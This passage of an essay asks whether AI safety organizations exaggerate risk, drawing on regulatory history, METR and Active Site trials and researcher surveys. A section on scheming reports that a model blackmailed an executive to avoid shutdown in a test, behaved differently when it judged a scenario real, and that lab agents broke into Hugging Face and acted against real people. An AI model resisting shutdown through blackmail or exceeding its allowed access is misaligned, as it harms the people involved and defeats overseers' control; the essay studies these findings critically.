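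The board resisted reform at first. John Robson, who became chairman in 1975, had few opinions about airlines but saw a rare chance to change something important. In July of that year, a group of the board's own employees under Roy Pulsifer produced the *Report of the CAB Special Staff on Regulatory Reform* (1975). According to a Hoover Institution essay, they recommended ending controls on entry, exit and fares within three to five years. The essay also describes a staff lawyer, Michael Roach, whose job was to write the board's reasons for giving a route to a particular airline. Nobody told him the reasons, so he made some up. The board adopted them without changing a word, and Roach decided that the system made no sense.

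President Carter made Alfred Kahn chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1977. Kahn was a Cornell economist on leave who had written a standard textbook on regulation and would rather have run the telecommunications regulator. "I didn't set out to deregulate," he said in his last interview (Regulation, 2011). He first changed the rules on overbooked flights. He also approved more discount fares, and gradually concluded that slow reform made matters worse. Most airlines and the pilots' unions opposed him. United, the largest airline, supported deregulation because the board had given it almost no new routes for years. Kahn left after 16 months, at about the time deregulation became law.

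President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978. The Civil Aeronautics Board's power over most domestic routes ended on the last day of 1981, and its power over domestic fares ended on 1 January 1983. The board itself would close on 1 January 1985 unless Congress intervened. In October 1979 it set up six task forces to find new homes for its staff and remaining functions. *The Civil Aeronautics Board Should Expand Its Sunset Planning* (General Accounting Office, 1980) criticized the task forces for counting jobs and neglecting functions left out of the Act. For example, the rules that compensated passengers for losing their seats on overbooked flights would lapse in 1983 unless the board rewrote them. The *Civil Aeronautics Board Sunset Act of 1984* transferred most of the remaining functions, and the staff who performed them, to the Department of Transportation. The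 board stopped regulating on 31 December 1984 (Library of Congress, 2022).

Neither Niskanen's theory nor the theory that regulators serve the industry they regulate predicts any of this. Derthick and Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation*, asked why commissions that everyone expected to obstruct reform had led it instead. One answer is that the people in charge were professors with jobs to go back to, which in the stalling model means a small *b*. Levine (1981), in *Revisionism Revised?*, rejected that answer because Robson and Marvin Cohen, Kahn's successor, were practising lawyers without tenure, and many of the staff who supported deregulation had ordinary careers. Levine was not a neutral judge because he had been a senior official at the board. Practising lawyers can usually find other work, so his reply is evidence against tenure as the explanation, but not against good outside job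 prospects in general.

There are other reasons to be careful about treating the board as an example. Two presidents in a row wanted deregulation and chose its chairmen, so its reform wasn't entirely voluntary. The reformers could also earn a great deal of credit. Robson remarked that "you don't get a chance to change things very significantly very often". In the model's terms, closing the board had a large *S*.

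Still, the board's leaders and staff did something unusually hard when they concluded that much of their task should never have existed. The smallpox campaign, by contrast, had finished its task. It probably helped that 40 years had passed and nobody had to disown their own idea. Founders still run many AI safety organizations, and they would find the same conclusion far more painful. It also helped that anyone could compare fares in California with fares elsewhere. A board member who wanted to defend regulation had to explain why unregulated flights cost half as much.

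### The commission without a closing date

Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to regulate the railways and later added trucking. In 1980 it lifted most of the regulation on both industries. The commission's chairman at the time, Darius Gaskins, who had been Kahn's chief economist, pushed for the change in trucking. But Congress set no closing date, and the commission lasted another 15 years with a much smaller staff. For most of that time, trucking companies still had to file their rates with it, although they could largely charge what they liked.

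The Congressional Research Service's *Abolishing a Federal Agency* explains that closing an agency is hard because groups with competing interests have a stake in it, and because someone has to decide what happens to each function and its resources. The Republicans who won Congress in 1994 finally abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, which closed at the end of 1995. According to the Surface Transportation Board's *ICC Information*, some of the commission's functions ended, most of the remaining trucking regulation went to the Department of Transportation, and railway regulation went to the new Surface Transportation Board. The *ICC Termination Act of 1995* also transferred the employees, property and records connected with the railway work to the Board.

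Many mines and farms can reach only one railway, and somebody still has to rule on mergers and on complaints about rates. Critics could call the Surface Transportation Board the Interstate Commerce Commission under another name, but they have a better case against the commission's last 15 years. An agency with a few useful duties can keep many useless ones, because its defenders can always point to the useful ones. An investigator would learn much more from comparing the commission's functions in 1979 with those of its successors in 1996 than from the change of name.

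### Marijuana and the Federal Bureau of Narcotics

The Federal Bureau of Narcotics comes closest to what critics say about AI safety groups. The US Treasury set it up in 1930 to enforce the laws on drugs such as heroin and cocaine, and Harry Anslinger ran it for the next 32 years. At first, the bureau played down the danger of marijuana. In its report for 1931, it complained that newspaper publicity "tends to magnify the extent of the evil". By 1937 Anslinger was supplying such publicity himself, in a magazine article called "Marijuana: Assassin of Youth". That August, Congress passed the Marihuana Tax Act, which in practice made the drug illegal.

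Howard Becker explained this in *Outsiders* as a moral crusade. On his account, the bureau's officials saw wrongdoing that they thought belonged under their authority and tried to persuade everyone else. They appealed to beliefs that most Americans already held, such as that people should control themselves and that seeking ecstasy for its own sake is wrong. As evidence, Becker counted marijuana articles in popular magazines. He found four in the two years up to June 1937 and 17 in the next two, and at least ten of those 17 showed signs of the bureau's help.

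Donald Dickson replied in *Bureaucracy and Morality* (1968) that Becker had overlooked the bureau's finances. Its appropriation fell by roughly a quarter between 1932 and the mid-1930s. A new federal offence would give its agents more to do and more arrests to report to Congress. Dickson didn't deny that officials believed what they said about marijuana, but he thought the threat to their budget explained why they acted when they did.

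The evidence doesn't settle the matter. The timing fits Dickson's explanation, since the bureau went from calm to alarm while its budget was shrinking, but many agencies lost money in the Depression, and most of them didn't start warning of a new threat. The bureau's appropriation didn't rise much after 1937, which might mean that money wasn't the aim, or that the campaign only prevented further cuts. Becker's count has a timing problem, because most of the articles appeared while Congress was already passing the law, or afterwards. The historian David Musto later put more weight on officials in the south-western states, who associated marijuana with Mexican immigrants and wanted the federal government to act. He thought the bureau had been reluctant to take on the job.

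Whatever the motive, people at the time could see that the case against marijuana was weak. William Woodward, who testified for the American Medical Association in 1937, pointed out that Congress was relying on newspaper stories. He asked why, if marijuana caused crime, nobody from the Bureau of Prisons had come to say how many prisoners used it. Anslinger also changed his argument. In 1937 he told Congress that marijuana users didn't move on to heroin, but by the 1950s he was saying that they did and that this was the main danger. An official who keeps a conclusion after replacing the reason for it probably didn't draw it from the evidence, though that could be as true of a crusader as of someone protecting a budget.

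### The year 2000 problem

Older programs stored only the last two digits of the year to save memory, so on 1 January 2000 many of them would read the date as 1900. Banks, power companies and governments spent years finding and repairing the faulty code. The Commerce Department estimated that this cost around $100 billion in the United States alone.

In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council to coordinate work on the Year 2000 computer problem, under a former budget official, John Koskinen. The Senate created a special committee, and the World Bank paid for an international coordination centre. These bodies didn't try to prolong the alarm. In November 1999 Koskinen's council said it expected no major national failures. All three published final reports and closed within a few months of 1 January 2000. The deadline was fixed, Koskinen's council relied heavily on staff from other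 agencies, and it would have been very hard to raise money for the problem once the date had passed.

Very little went wrong when computer clocks reached the year 2000. American spy satellites stopped delivering usable pictures for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Officials took the lack of serious failures as proof that the repairs had worked, while sceptics thought it proved that the danger had been a myth that benefited the consultants who sold both the inspections and the repairs.

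The calm by itself supports neither side. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks the danger is equally likely to have been real or exaggerated. A country that made repairs had a 2% chance of disaster if the danger was real and a 1% chance if it was exaggerated. When nothing happens, the reader's estimate that the danger was real barely moves, from 50% to 49.7%. A similar country that did nothing had a 90% chance of disaster if the danger was real and the same 1% chance if it was exaggerated. If nothing happens there either, the estimate drops to 9%.

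Italy and Russia started preparing for the Y2K bug late and spent little on it, and their computers got through the start of 2000 about as well as American ones. The economist John Quiggin wrote in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries had done almost nothing and had also been fine. He concluded that most of the spending had been unnecessary.

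But the countries and firms that did little differed somewhat from those that did a lot. Russia depended less on computers, and its engineers were used to running systems by hand. Latecomers also got software that suppliers had already repaired at other people's expense. If a country that depended less on computers would have had only a 30% chance of disaster, the reader's estimate falls to 41% instead of 9%. Small firms in the same country are a better comparison, because they used the same banks and power lines as the big ones. But they too mostly ran standard software that somebody else had fixed, and a shop, unlike a pension fund, can write its invoices by hand for a week.

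The most informative comparison is between repaired and unrepaired copies of the same system. Engineers could set the clock forward on an unrepaired copy to see what failed. Customers sometimes triggered such failures by accident. In 1997, a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its cash registers because they kept crashing when shoppers used credit cards that expired in 2000. Failures like this show that some of the work was needed, but not that all $100 billion of it was. Quiggin is probably right that many organizations would have done better to leave minor systems alone and fix whatever broke.

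### Judging a new AI institute

Lewis's rate gives a reviewer a rough idea of how long a government AI institute is likely to last. It suits a new body better than Kaufman's because Lewis followed agencies from their creation. At that rate, about a third of new agencies would end within ten years, but Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that the risk peaks about five years after an agency begins. Surviving for ten years is therefore not suspicious in itself, and closing after an election doesn't show that an institute was useless. Both the American and the British figures suggest that the reviewer should look first at who won the election.

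The institute's own conduct is more informative. The Civil Aeronautics Board let its staff write a report that argued for abolishing most of the board's work, and then published it. A reviewer could ask whether an AI institute's staff have ever recommended dropping a test or line of research because the danger proved minor, and what happened to those who did. Given the narcotics bureau's history, a reviewer could also compare what the institute said about a danger before and after a budget cut, and check whether new data arrived in between. If the tone changed without new data, the institute would need to explain why.

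The year 2000 problem suggests that an institute should immediately start recording what difference its recommended safeguards make. If developers add a safeguard on its advice and no disaster follows, people will later argue about whether it was needed. To provide evidence, the institute could test the same model with and without the safeguard in a closed environment and keep the results. Such a test covers only the misuse or failures that the testers think of. Programmers could test for the year 2000 problem by setting a clock forward, but it is much harder to design a test for a danger that may appear only in later models.

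This evidence can't establish how likely an agency is to exaggerate when its problem shrinks. Kaufman and Lewis counted hundreds of agencies but didn't record what happened to their problems. The four cases here include that information, but they are famous and mostly American, and the airline board is famous partly because it surprised people. To estimate the likelihood, a researcher would have to list agencies with shrinking problems without first looking at how they behaved, and then find a way to distinguish deliberate exaggeration from honest mistakes.

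## Checking whether findings lean towards alarm

A funder who wants to know whether one AI safety organization exaggerates has an easier job than a researcher studying whole classes of agencies, because much of what the organization found is public. The funder needs to know how often the organization reports alarming findings when risk is high and how often it does so when risk is low. Counting alarming reports isn't enough, because even an honest evaluator would produce nothing else in a year when every model it tested was dangerous.

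Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a risk is high. An even-handed organization raises an alarm in 60% of high-risk cases and 30% of low-risk ones. Over 100 cases of each kind, 60 of its 90 alarms are correct, so one alarm raises the reader's estimate to 67%. A biased organization raises an alarm in 90% of high-risk cases and 80% of low-risk ones. Only 90 of its 170 alarms are correct, so one alarm raises the estimate to just 53%. Its reassurance is much more informative than its alarms. It gives reassurance in only 10 of the high-risk cases and 20 of the low-risk ones, so reassurance lowers the estimate to 33%, slightly below the 36% that reassurance from the even-handed organization would produce.

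The biased organization would have to raise about six alarms, each based on new evidence, to move the reader as far as one alarm from the even-handed organization. Six posts about the same experiment count as one alarm. These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured them for a real AI safety organization, but an organization's publications give some idea of them.

### Collecting and sorting the record

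An investigator should start by choosing a period and collecting everything the organization published in it, including blog posts, testimony and fundraising appeals. The organization's own list may be incomplete. METR's page of updates has 14 entries for 2026, up to 5 November. Judging by their titles and one-line summaries, five raise concern, such as a post warning that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, and none clearly lowers it. Six are reviews or evaluations that an investigator would have to open to classify, and three deal with METR's own affairs. But the page leaves out METR's research posts, including those about its most reassuring results, so relying on it alone would make METR's output look more alarming than it is.

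Two people, ideally without seeing the organization's name, should then separately sort the items by whether each would make an informed reader more worried, less worried or neither. They should judge each finding against what people expected at the time. A model doing half as well as an expert can be alarming or reassuring, depending on whether people expected it to fail or to beat the expert.

Missing results are harder to deal with. Suppose the even-handed organization publishes all its alarming results but shelves half of the reassuring ones. When risk is low, 100 studies would produce 30 alarming papers and 35 reassuring ones. Every paper would be accurate, but 46% would be alarming instead of 30%. An investigator can look for studies that never appeared in grant announcements, job advertisements, conference talks and registered study plans, and ask what became of them. The investigator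 can also compare how long alarming and reassuring results took to come out.

The next check is to compare headlines with methods, because an organization can collect data honestly and then present them in the most frightening way, as Pisani admitted doing with AIDS figures. An investigator should read the method first and write down what it could show before looking at the title, summary and press release. Finally, it helps to compare the organization's conclusions with those of people who have other interests, such as a company that sells the model or an academic who could build a reputation by proving the organization wrong.

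### A trial that surprised the people who ran it

METR's trial of AI programming tools is a good test of these checks, because the result went against what many of its staff believed. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts in economics had predicted a 39% cut, and those in machine learning 38%.

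METR studies programmers partly because faster programming could speed up AI research, so its finding of a slowdown was reassuring. METR published the paper in July 2025, a month after it finished collecting the data.

In notes on scientific communication written that August, METR (2025) described how it chose the headline. Many of its researchers thought that AI was advancing quickly and that humanity was unprepared. They also had a respectable reason to play down the slowdown, since the true figure could have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, while the evidence that programmers overestimate AI's help was much firmer. METR considered leading with the overestimate, but decided that this would give too little weight to a measured effect, particularly one in tension with its earlier work on how long a task AI can complete. METR also conceded that many readers had taken that earlier work to cover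 every kind of task, when it covered only software tasks that a computer can score, and that the blog post should have been clearer. This is METR's own account, and outsiders can't check what its staff discussed, but they can see that the chart's title announced the slowdown.

In February, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part in the original trial now finished about 18% faster with AI, with a range from 38% faster to 9% slower. The newcomers were about 4% faster, with a range that also included no effect. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, even for half their tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted holding back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put people off. It concluded that the true speedup was likely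 to be larger, but called the data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger.

A critic could point out that METR's main corrections all make AI look more powerful. But the corrections are based on what the programmers told METR, and an organization that wanted to raise alarm could have put the 18% figure in a headline and the problems in an appendix.

People with a commercial interest in AI rated it more highly than METR did. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, contrasts METR's trial with an internal Anthropic study in which engineers estimated large gains. The programmers in METR's trial, run by Becker and colleagues, also felt faster while working more slowly, which is a good reason to distrust such estimates. *Vibe Coding* also cites records of 22,000 developers from the software company Faros AI. Individual gains persisted in those records, but bugs and code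 review time grew several times faster. An AI company with tools to sell and an evaluator that wanted to frighten people would both have preferred a speedup in 2025, so neither interest explains the slowdown METR published.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Many warnings about AI and biological weapons rest on written tests, on which models now often beat experts. The research group Active Site tested whether that knowledge helps beginners in the laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with some safeguards switched off.

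Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but even that difference could easily have been chance. Because so few people finished, the main result was compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial found no sign of a large effect on completing the work, but it can't show that AI doesn't help.

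The researchers then pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success at a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Analyses chosen after a disappointing result deserve suspicion, since researchers who want a particular answer can usually find a model that gives it. But the summary puts the main result first and states that the pooled analysis came later. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, written for a wider public, also reports the lack of a significant advantage before the positive trend. The paper appeared about six months after the laboratory work ended, which is not suspiciously long for a trial of this size.

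A researcher who helped run the trial wrote in a post for METR (2026) that the result surprised most specialists and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The researcher also recommends such trials about twice a year and mentions that Active Site is hiring. This resembles the pattern Howard Becker described, since good news was followed by a request for more work. The request also has an innocent explanation, because four new leading models came out during the trial and its result was already going out of date. The researcher's warning that trials may underestimate what AI can do is plausible too, as about 40% of participants never uploaded a picture for the models to examine.

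Before the results were out, Active Site asked the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores predictions, to find out what people expected. The institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's answers. The forecasters also thought that if a future trial found AI making novices five times as successful, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high. A funder can use such forecasts to judge whether an organization reacts to its results as much as it said it would.

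*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study from the data company Scale, had far more alarming results. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and on three of four tests they beat experts who had only the internet. But the novices worked only on computers, not in a laboratory. The study concludes that AI greatly helps novices with biological tasks once reserved for trained people. That is true of answering questions and designing on screen, but someone who read only the conclusion might think it also applied to laboratory work, which Active Site's trial gives reason to doubt.

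### Scheming and blackmail

The strongest criticism of the field's methods came from researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, whose budget depends on ministers continuing to worry about AI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming, in which an AI model secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. In one attempt, the psychologist Herbert Terrace at first believed that a chimpanzee called Nim was forming sentences in sign language, but when he studied the films, he found that Nim was mostly copying the teachers.

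The institute's researchers thought that studies of scheming relied too much on striking anecdotes, read human motives into models too readily and lacked a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also wrote, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that most AI safety researchers are sincerely worried and so may be "naturally prone to over-interpret in favour of 'rogue' AI behaviours". This is the best evidence that AI safety research leans towards alarm, and it concerns how people interpret results rather than whether they invent them. But weak experiments don't prove that models don't scheme, just as Terrace's films didn't prove that no ape could learn a language.

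The best-known example of this kind of research is a study Anthropic published in June 2025. A team including Evan Hubinger had 16 models from several developers handle email at an invented company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, then Anthropic's leading model, tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs.

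Critics objected that the researchers had written the affair into the emails, set the deadline and left the model few other ways of avoiding replacement. They argued that a system trained on many stories had simply continued one. The researchers had acknowledged much of this in the study. They wrote that they had deliberately limited the model's options and knew of no such behaviour in real use, and they defended the work as a way to find dangerous behaviour before it does harm. They also reported that Claude resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs in which it wrote that it was in a test. That counts against the idea that the model was only playing along, although the comparison wasn't randomized and what a model writes about its beliefs may not explain what it does.

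The 96% therefore applies to one scenario, and many people repeated it without mentioning the scenario. A reader also needs to know how many scenarios the researchers tried. Suppose a model misbehaves in only 1% of the situations a team could invent. If the team tries 200, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one where the model misbehaves, and it could then rerun that one until it had an impressive percentage. The result would be real, and useful to engineers fixing the fault, but it would be very weak evidence of how the model behaves in an office.

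A year later, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models carried out real break-ins. OpenAI paused part of its work on new models after its agents got into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). These events refute the claim that models misbehave only in made-up stories. The companies also had reason not to invent the break-ins, since both had to admit that they had lost control of their own software.

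The break-ins don't confirm the blackmail study, because a model can break into a website to finish a task without trying to avoid being replaced. They also can't show how common such behaviour is, since the companies decide which incidents to announce and outsiders don't know how many million times agents ran without trouble. Axios reported the OpenAI incident alongside an essay by Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, about agents that might earn money and buy their own computing power. Ball was describing a possibility, so his essay, unlike the break-in, isn't evidence of what agents have done.

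Claims about a model's abilities are often easier to check than claims about its motives. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and sceptics suspected a sales pitch. That June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but thought it unclear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. Anthropic's warning was therefore partly right, and an investigator should record it that way. Classing every mixed result as either "alarm" or "reassurance" would make an organization look more or less biased than it is.

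### Whether researchers with no stake are worried

Critics would have a stronger case if the only people worried about AI were those who work for safety organizations. Alexander responds by citing a 2024 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The survey covered 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and 72% wanted safety research to have higher priority.

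How far this shows concern among disinterested people depends on who answered. AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which used very similar methods, went to about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 (roughly 15%) replied. A commenter on Grace's (2024) summary of the results, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, objected that researchers who saw little risk might not have opened the survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how much self-selection can matter. Before a Harvard event on AI's existential risk, the audience gave a median answer of around 50% to a question adapted from the 2023 survey, compared with 5% among the researchers surveyed.

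AI Impacts' *FAQ* makes a good case that enthusiasts didn't produce the 2023 result. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very intelligent machines also gave a median of 5%.

That last comparison accounts for people who answered because they were worried, but not for people who refused because they found the questions absurd. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them were written from the viewpoint of people who expect AI to end in disaster. A tiny informal poll suggested that about 10% of those who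 didn't respond had stayed away because of their opinions, though AI Impacts thinks that unlikely. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart put the share who saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. Even if the poll was right and all the objectors would have answered below 10%, the range would fall only to about 35% to 47%, assuming the other non-respondents thought like those who replied.

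Even if the bias were much stronger, many researchers would still be worried. Suppose that half of the respondents in 2024 saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that researchers with this view were three times as likely to reply as everyone else. The true share among those invited would then be 25%. Nobody has shown a bias that large, and the vague invitation makes it unlikely.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a rival survey by University College London, seems to show less alarm. It covered more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 54% of them saw more benefits than risks in AI and 9% saw more risks. Asked to say in their own words what worried them most, only about 3% named a threat to human existence, while 11% named malicious use and 4% named the control of AI or its alignment with human values.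 Karanam, one of the researchers who ran the survey, gave *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* the subtitle "Our survey suggests not".

That headline claims more than the survey question can support. A person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry most about fraud, which is happening now. AI Impacts also points out that only 4% of those contacted answered the London survey. AI Impacts has an interest in defending its own survey, and the London team studies responsible innovation, a field that benefits when people care about AI's present effects. The two surveys are fairly consistent if many researchers believe catastrophe is possible but don't think about it much.

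Most of these researchers don't depend on AI safety grants, and strict limits on AI would hurt many of them. They still have some stake, because they benefit when the public thinks their subject is important. AI Impacts depends on donors, and it answers the suspicion that it wants to please them by saying that money for such surveys has been easy to find. That answer is weak, since critics would say donors give readily because they like the results. The payment to respondents and the vague wording of the invitation are a much better defence. The survey is good evidence that concern extends well beyond people whose jobs depend on it, but it is a poor guide to how large the danger is, and AI Impacts also warns against treating the forecasts as reliable.

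### A field that reviews its own work

A small field can develop a bias without anyone exaggerating. According to Transformer, a news publication about AI, AI safety researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area often share offices, funders, houses and sometimes partners. They publish much of their work on preprint servers or on LessWrong, an internet forum, without waiting for academic journals. Transformer gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so it was describing the field's insularity partly as an insider.

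Safety researchers outside universities who skip formal peer review do so mainly because it is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which in this field is "like three years in the rest of the world". Formal review in computer science also has serious problems, and overworked reviewers sometimes use a chatbot to write their reviews. But when David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked these researchers why they didn't publish in the usual places, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

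That answer describes how errors go unnoticed. Ten readers who already expect AI models to deceive their makers will catch mistakes in a draft's statistics but probably miss a duller explanation of the model's behaviour. The bias needn't be towards alarm, since friends can talk each other into trusting a safeguard. It can affect the choice of subject as well. Transformer also reports that language-processing researchers are frustrated because newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, tend to rediscover existing methods.

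An investigator can quickly check whether outsiders commented on a paper by reading its acknowledgements. METR states in its notes on scientific communication that it writes for a sceptical audience, yet at least two of the three people thanked there for comments worked at METR. That is natural for notes about its own practices, but it would be a bad sign in a paper announcing a new danger. METR did better in its programming trial, where it asked outside economists and machine-learning specialists for predictions and published how wrong they were. The data from both trials are also public, so a critic with no connection to METR can redo the analysis.

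### The count that nobody has made

AI safety organizations do publish good news. METR and Active Site both published reassuring results prominently and without suspicious delay, and government researchers attacked some of the field's most alarming work. METR also raised about $71 million in the six months before August 2026, which suggests that the programming trial didn't ruin its standing with donors. But research on scheming has had weaknesses that tend to make models look worse, and people outside the field often repeat its results without the conditions attached. These are all famous cases, and a defender or a critic could easily pick a different set.

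Nobody seems to have collected everything a group of safety organizations published over several years, sorted it without knowing the source, searched for missing studies and compared the warnings with what happened later. Detecting a large bias would take only a few cases. Suppose an investigator found ten cases in which the risk later proved low. At the invented rates used earlier, the even-handed organization would raise a false alarm in about three of them and the biased one in about eight. Classifying an organization as biased if it raised six or more false alarms would be wrong less than 5% of the time for either kind. Distinguishing a false-alarm rate of 30% from one of 45% with similar confidence would take about 110 cases.

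Finding cases with a settled answer would be the hardest part. Nobody can yet tell whether a warning about human extinction is right, and developers often add safeguards after a warning, so a correct one may later look false. An investigator could begin with narrower claims that are easier to settle, such as whether the next generation of models will help novices grow cells or whether a new model can break into a particular kind of network. The results would only show how an organization handles claims that people can check, and it might be less careful with the ones they can't.

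## Checking whether success could ever be declared

An organization can report every result fairly and still define its task so loosely that no result would complete it. To check for this, an investigator should look for an exit condition, which is a result, stated in advance, that would lead the organization to close, shrink or change its task. If the organization has stated one and the result has occurred, the investigator can check whether the organization did what it said it would.

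METR, for example, describes its mission as publishing evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", and doesn't name a result that would lead it to stop. This is only weak evidence against METR, because weather services don't have exit conditions either. A footnote to the same description is more informative. In it, METR explains that it no longer lists finding new security flaws in software among the things AI will probably do one day, because AI can now do it. An investigator would want METR to keep the same kind of public record of warnings that don't come true.

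Some organizations have kept to smaller conditions. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests and named three changes it would make before resuming: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made these changes and could resume most of the work. That counts in AISI's favour, but it wanted to resume anyway, and a promise to stop work is much harder to keep.

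The same check can be applied to a single test. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's AI institute advises evaluators with limited resources to decide first whose decision a test will inform and which results would change the next step. An evaluator could save money by skipping a test that would lead to the same recommendation whatever the result.

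### What became of stated aims

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. It gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI said the team would succeed if its evidence and arguments convinced other machine learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. This leaves the verdict partly to people whose careers depend on the problem, but it is a more definite commitment than most safety organizations have made.

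In May 2024, ten months after OpenAI formed the team, Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said the change was meant to spread safety work through the company.

This record fits outside pressure, which came from the team's own employer. It doesn't fit displacement, because the team neither swapped its goal for an easier one nor announced a success it hadn't had. Under the Shirky principle, one would have expected the team to try to preserve its problem, but it lost the chance to work on the problem because the company had other priorities. Leike gave up less than that might suggest, since he was leading similar work at Anthropic within weeks. The team's four-year deadline is July 2027,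 but the team no longer exists.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) admitted failure voluntarily. In 2017 it started a new set of research projects on making advanced AI safe, most of which it kept secret. In December 2020 it announced that the effort had largely failed, because its two leading researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. MIRI had no settled replacement at the time. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research and press for an international agreement to halt the development of AI smarter than people, because it thought research like its own was extremely unlikely to succeed in time.

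This looks like honest revision, because an organization worried about its income would probably have announced the failure and the new plan together. Large gifts of cryptocurrency in 2021 reduced the financial risk of candour, though MIRI couldn't have counted on them when it admitted the failure. A sceptic can still object that MIRI treated its own failure as a reason for more alarm. That alarm is half justified, since years of fruitless work by capable people are evidence that a problem is hard, but they are little evidence about whether AI will be dangerous if nobody solves it. The new aim is easier to check than the old one, because anyone could see whether governments had signed a treaty. An investigator should also ask MIRI what evidence would persuade it that no treaty was needed.

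Governments changed the aims of the public institutes, though the British one seems to have kept most of its original goal. In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. He also said its work would not change, and much of it hasn't. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* still describes the institute as dedicated to "AI safety and security research", and in 2026 the institute published a good deal on how people might lose the ability to oversee AI, which has little to do with ordinary crime.

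The United States made a deeper change in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre still tests models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, but it is now also the industry's main contact in government and has to resist burdensome foreign rules on American technology. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) named a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" as a partner. This may be the same body under a third name.

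Both renamings came within a year of a change of governing party, much as one would expect from Lewis's figures on American agencies. Neither government claimed that AI had become safe. Both openly changed which dangers they would fund research on, so the record is consistent with outside pressure and, in the American case, also with goal succession.

The institutes' international network is harder to classify. Its ten members founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and says it has "re-focused" on the science behind AI evaluation. Its first guidance, finished in 2026, is meant to help outside evaluators support the "trusted adoption" of AI. It covers tests that a computer can grade, mostly of what models can do. It leaves out the subjects that bear most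 directly on danger: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of whether AI helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, and how to interpret results.

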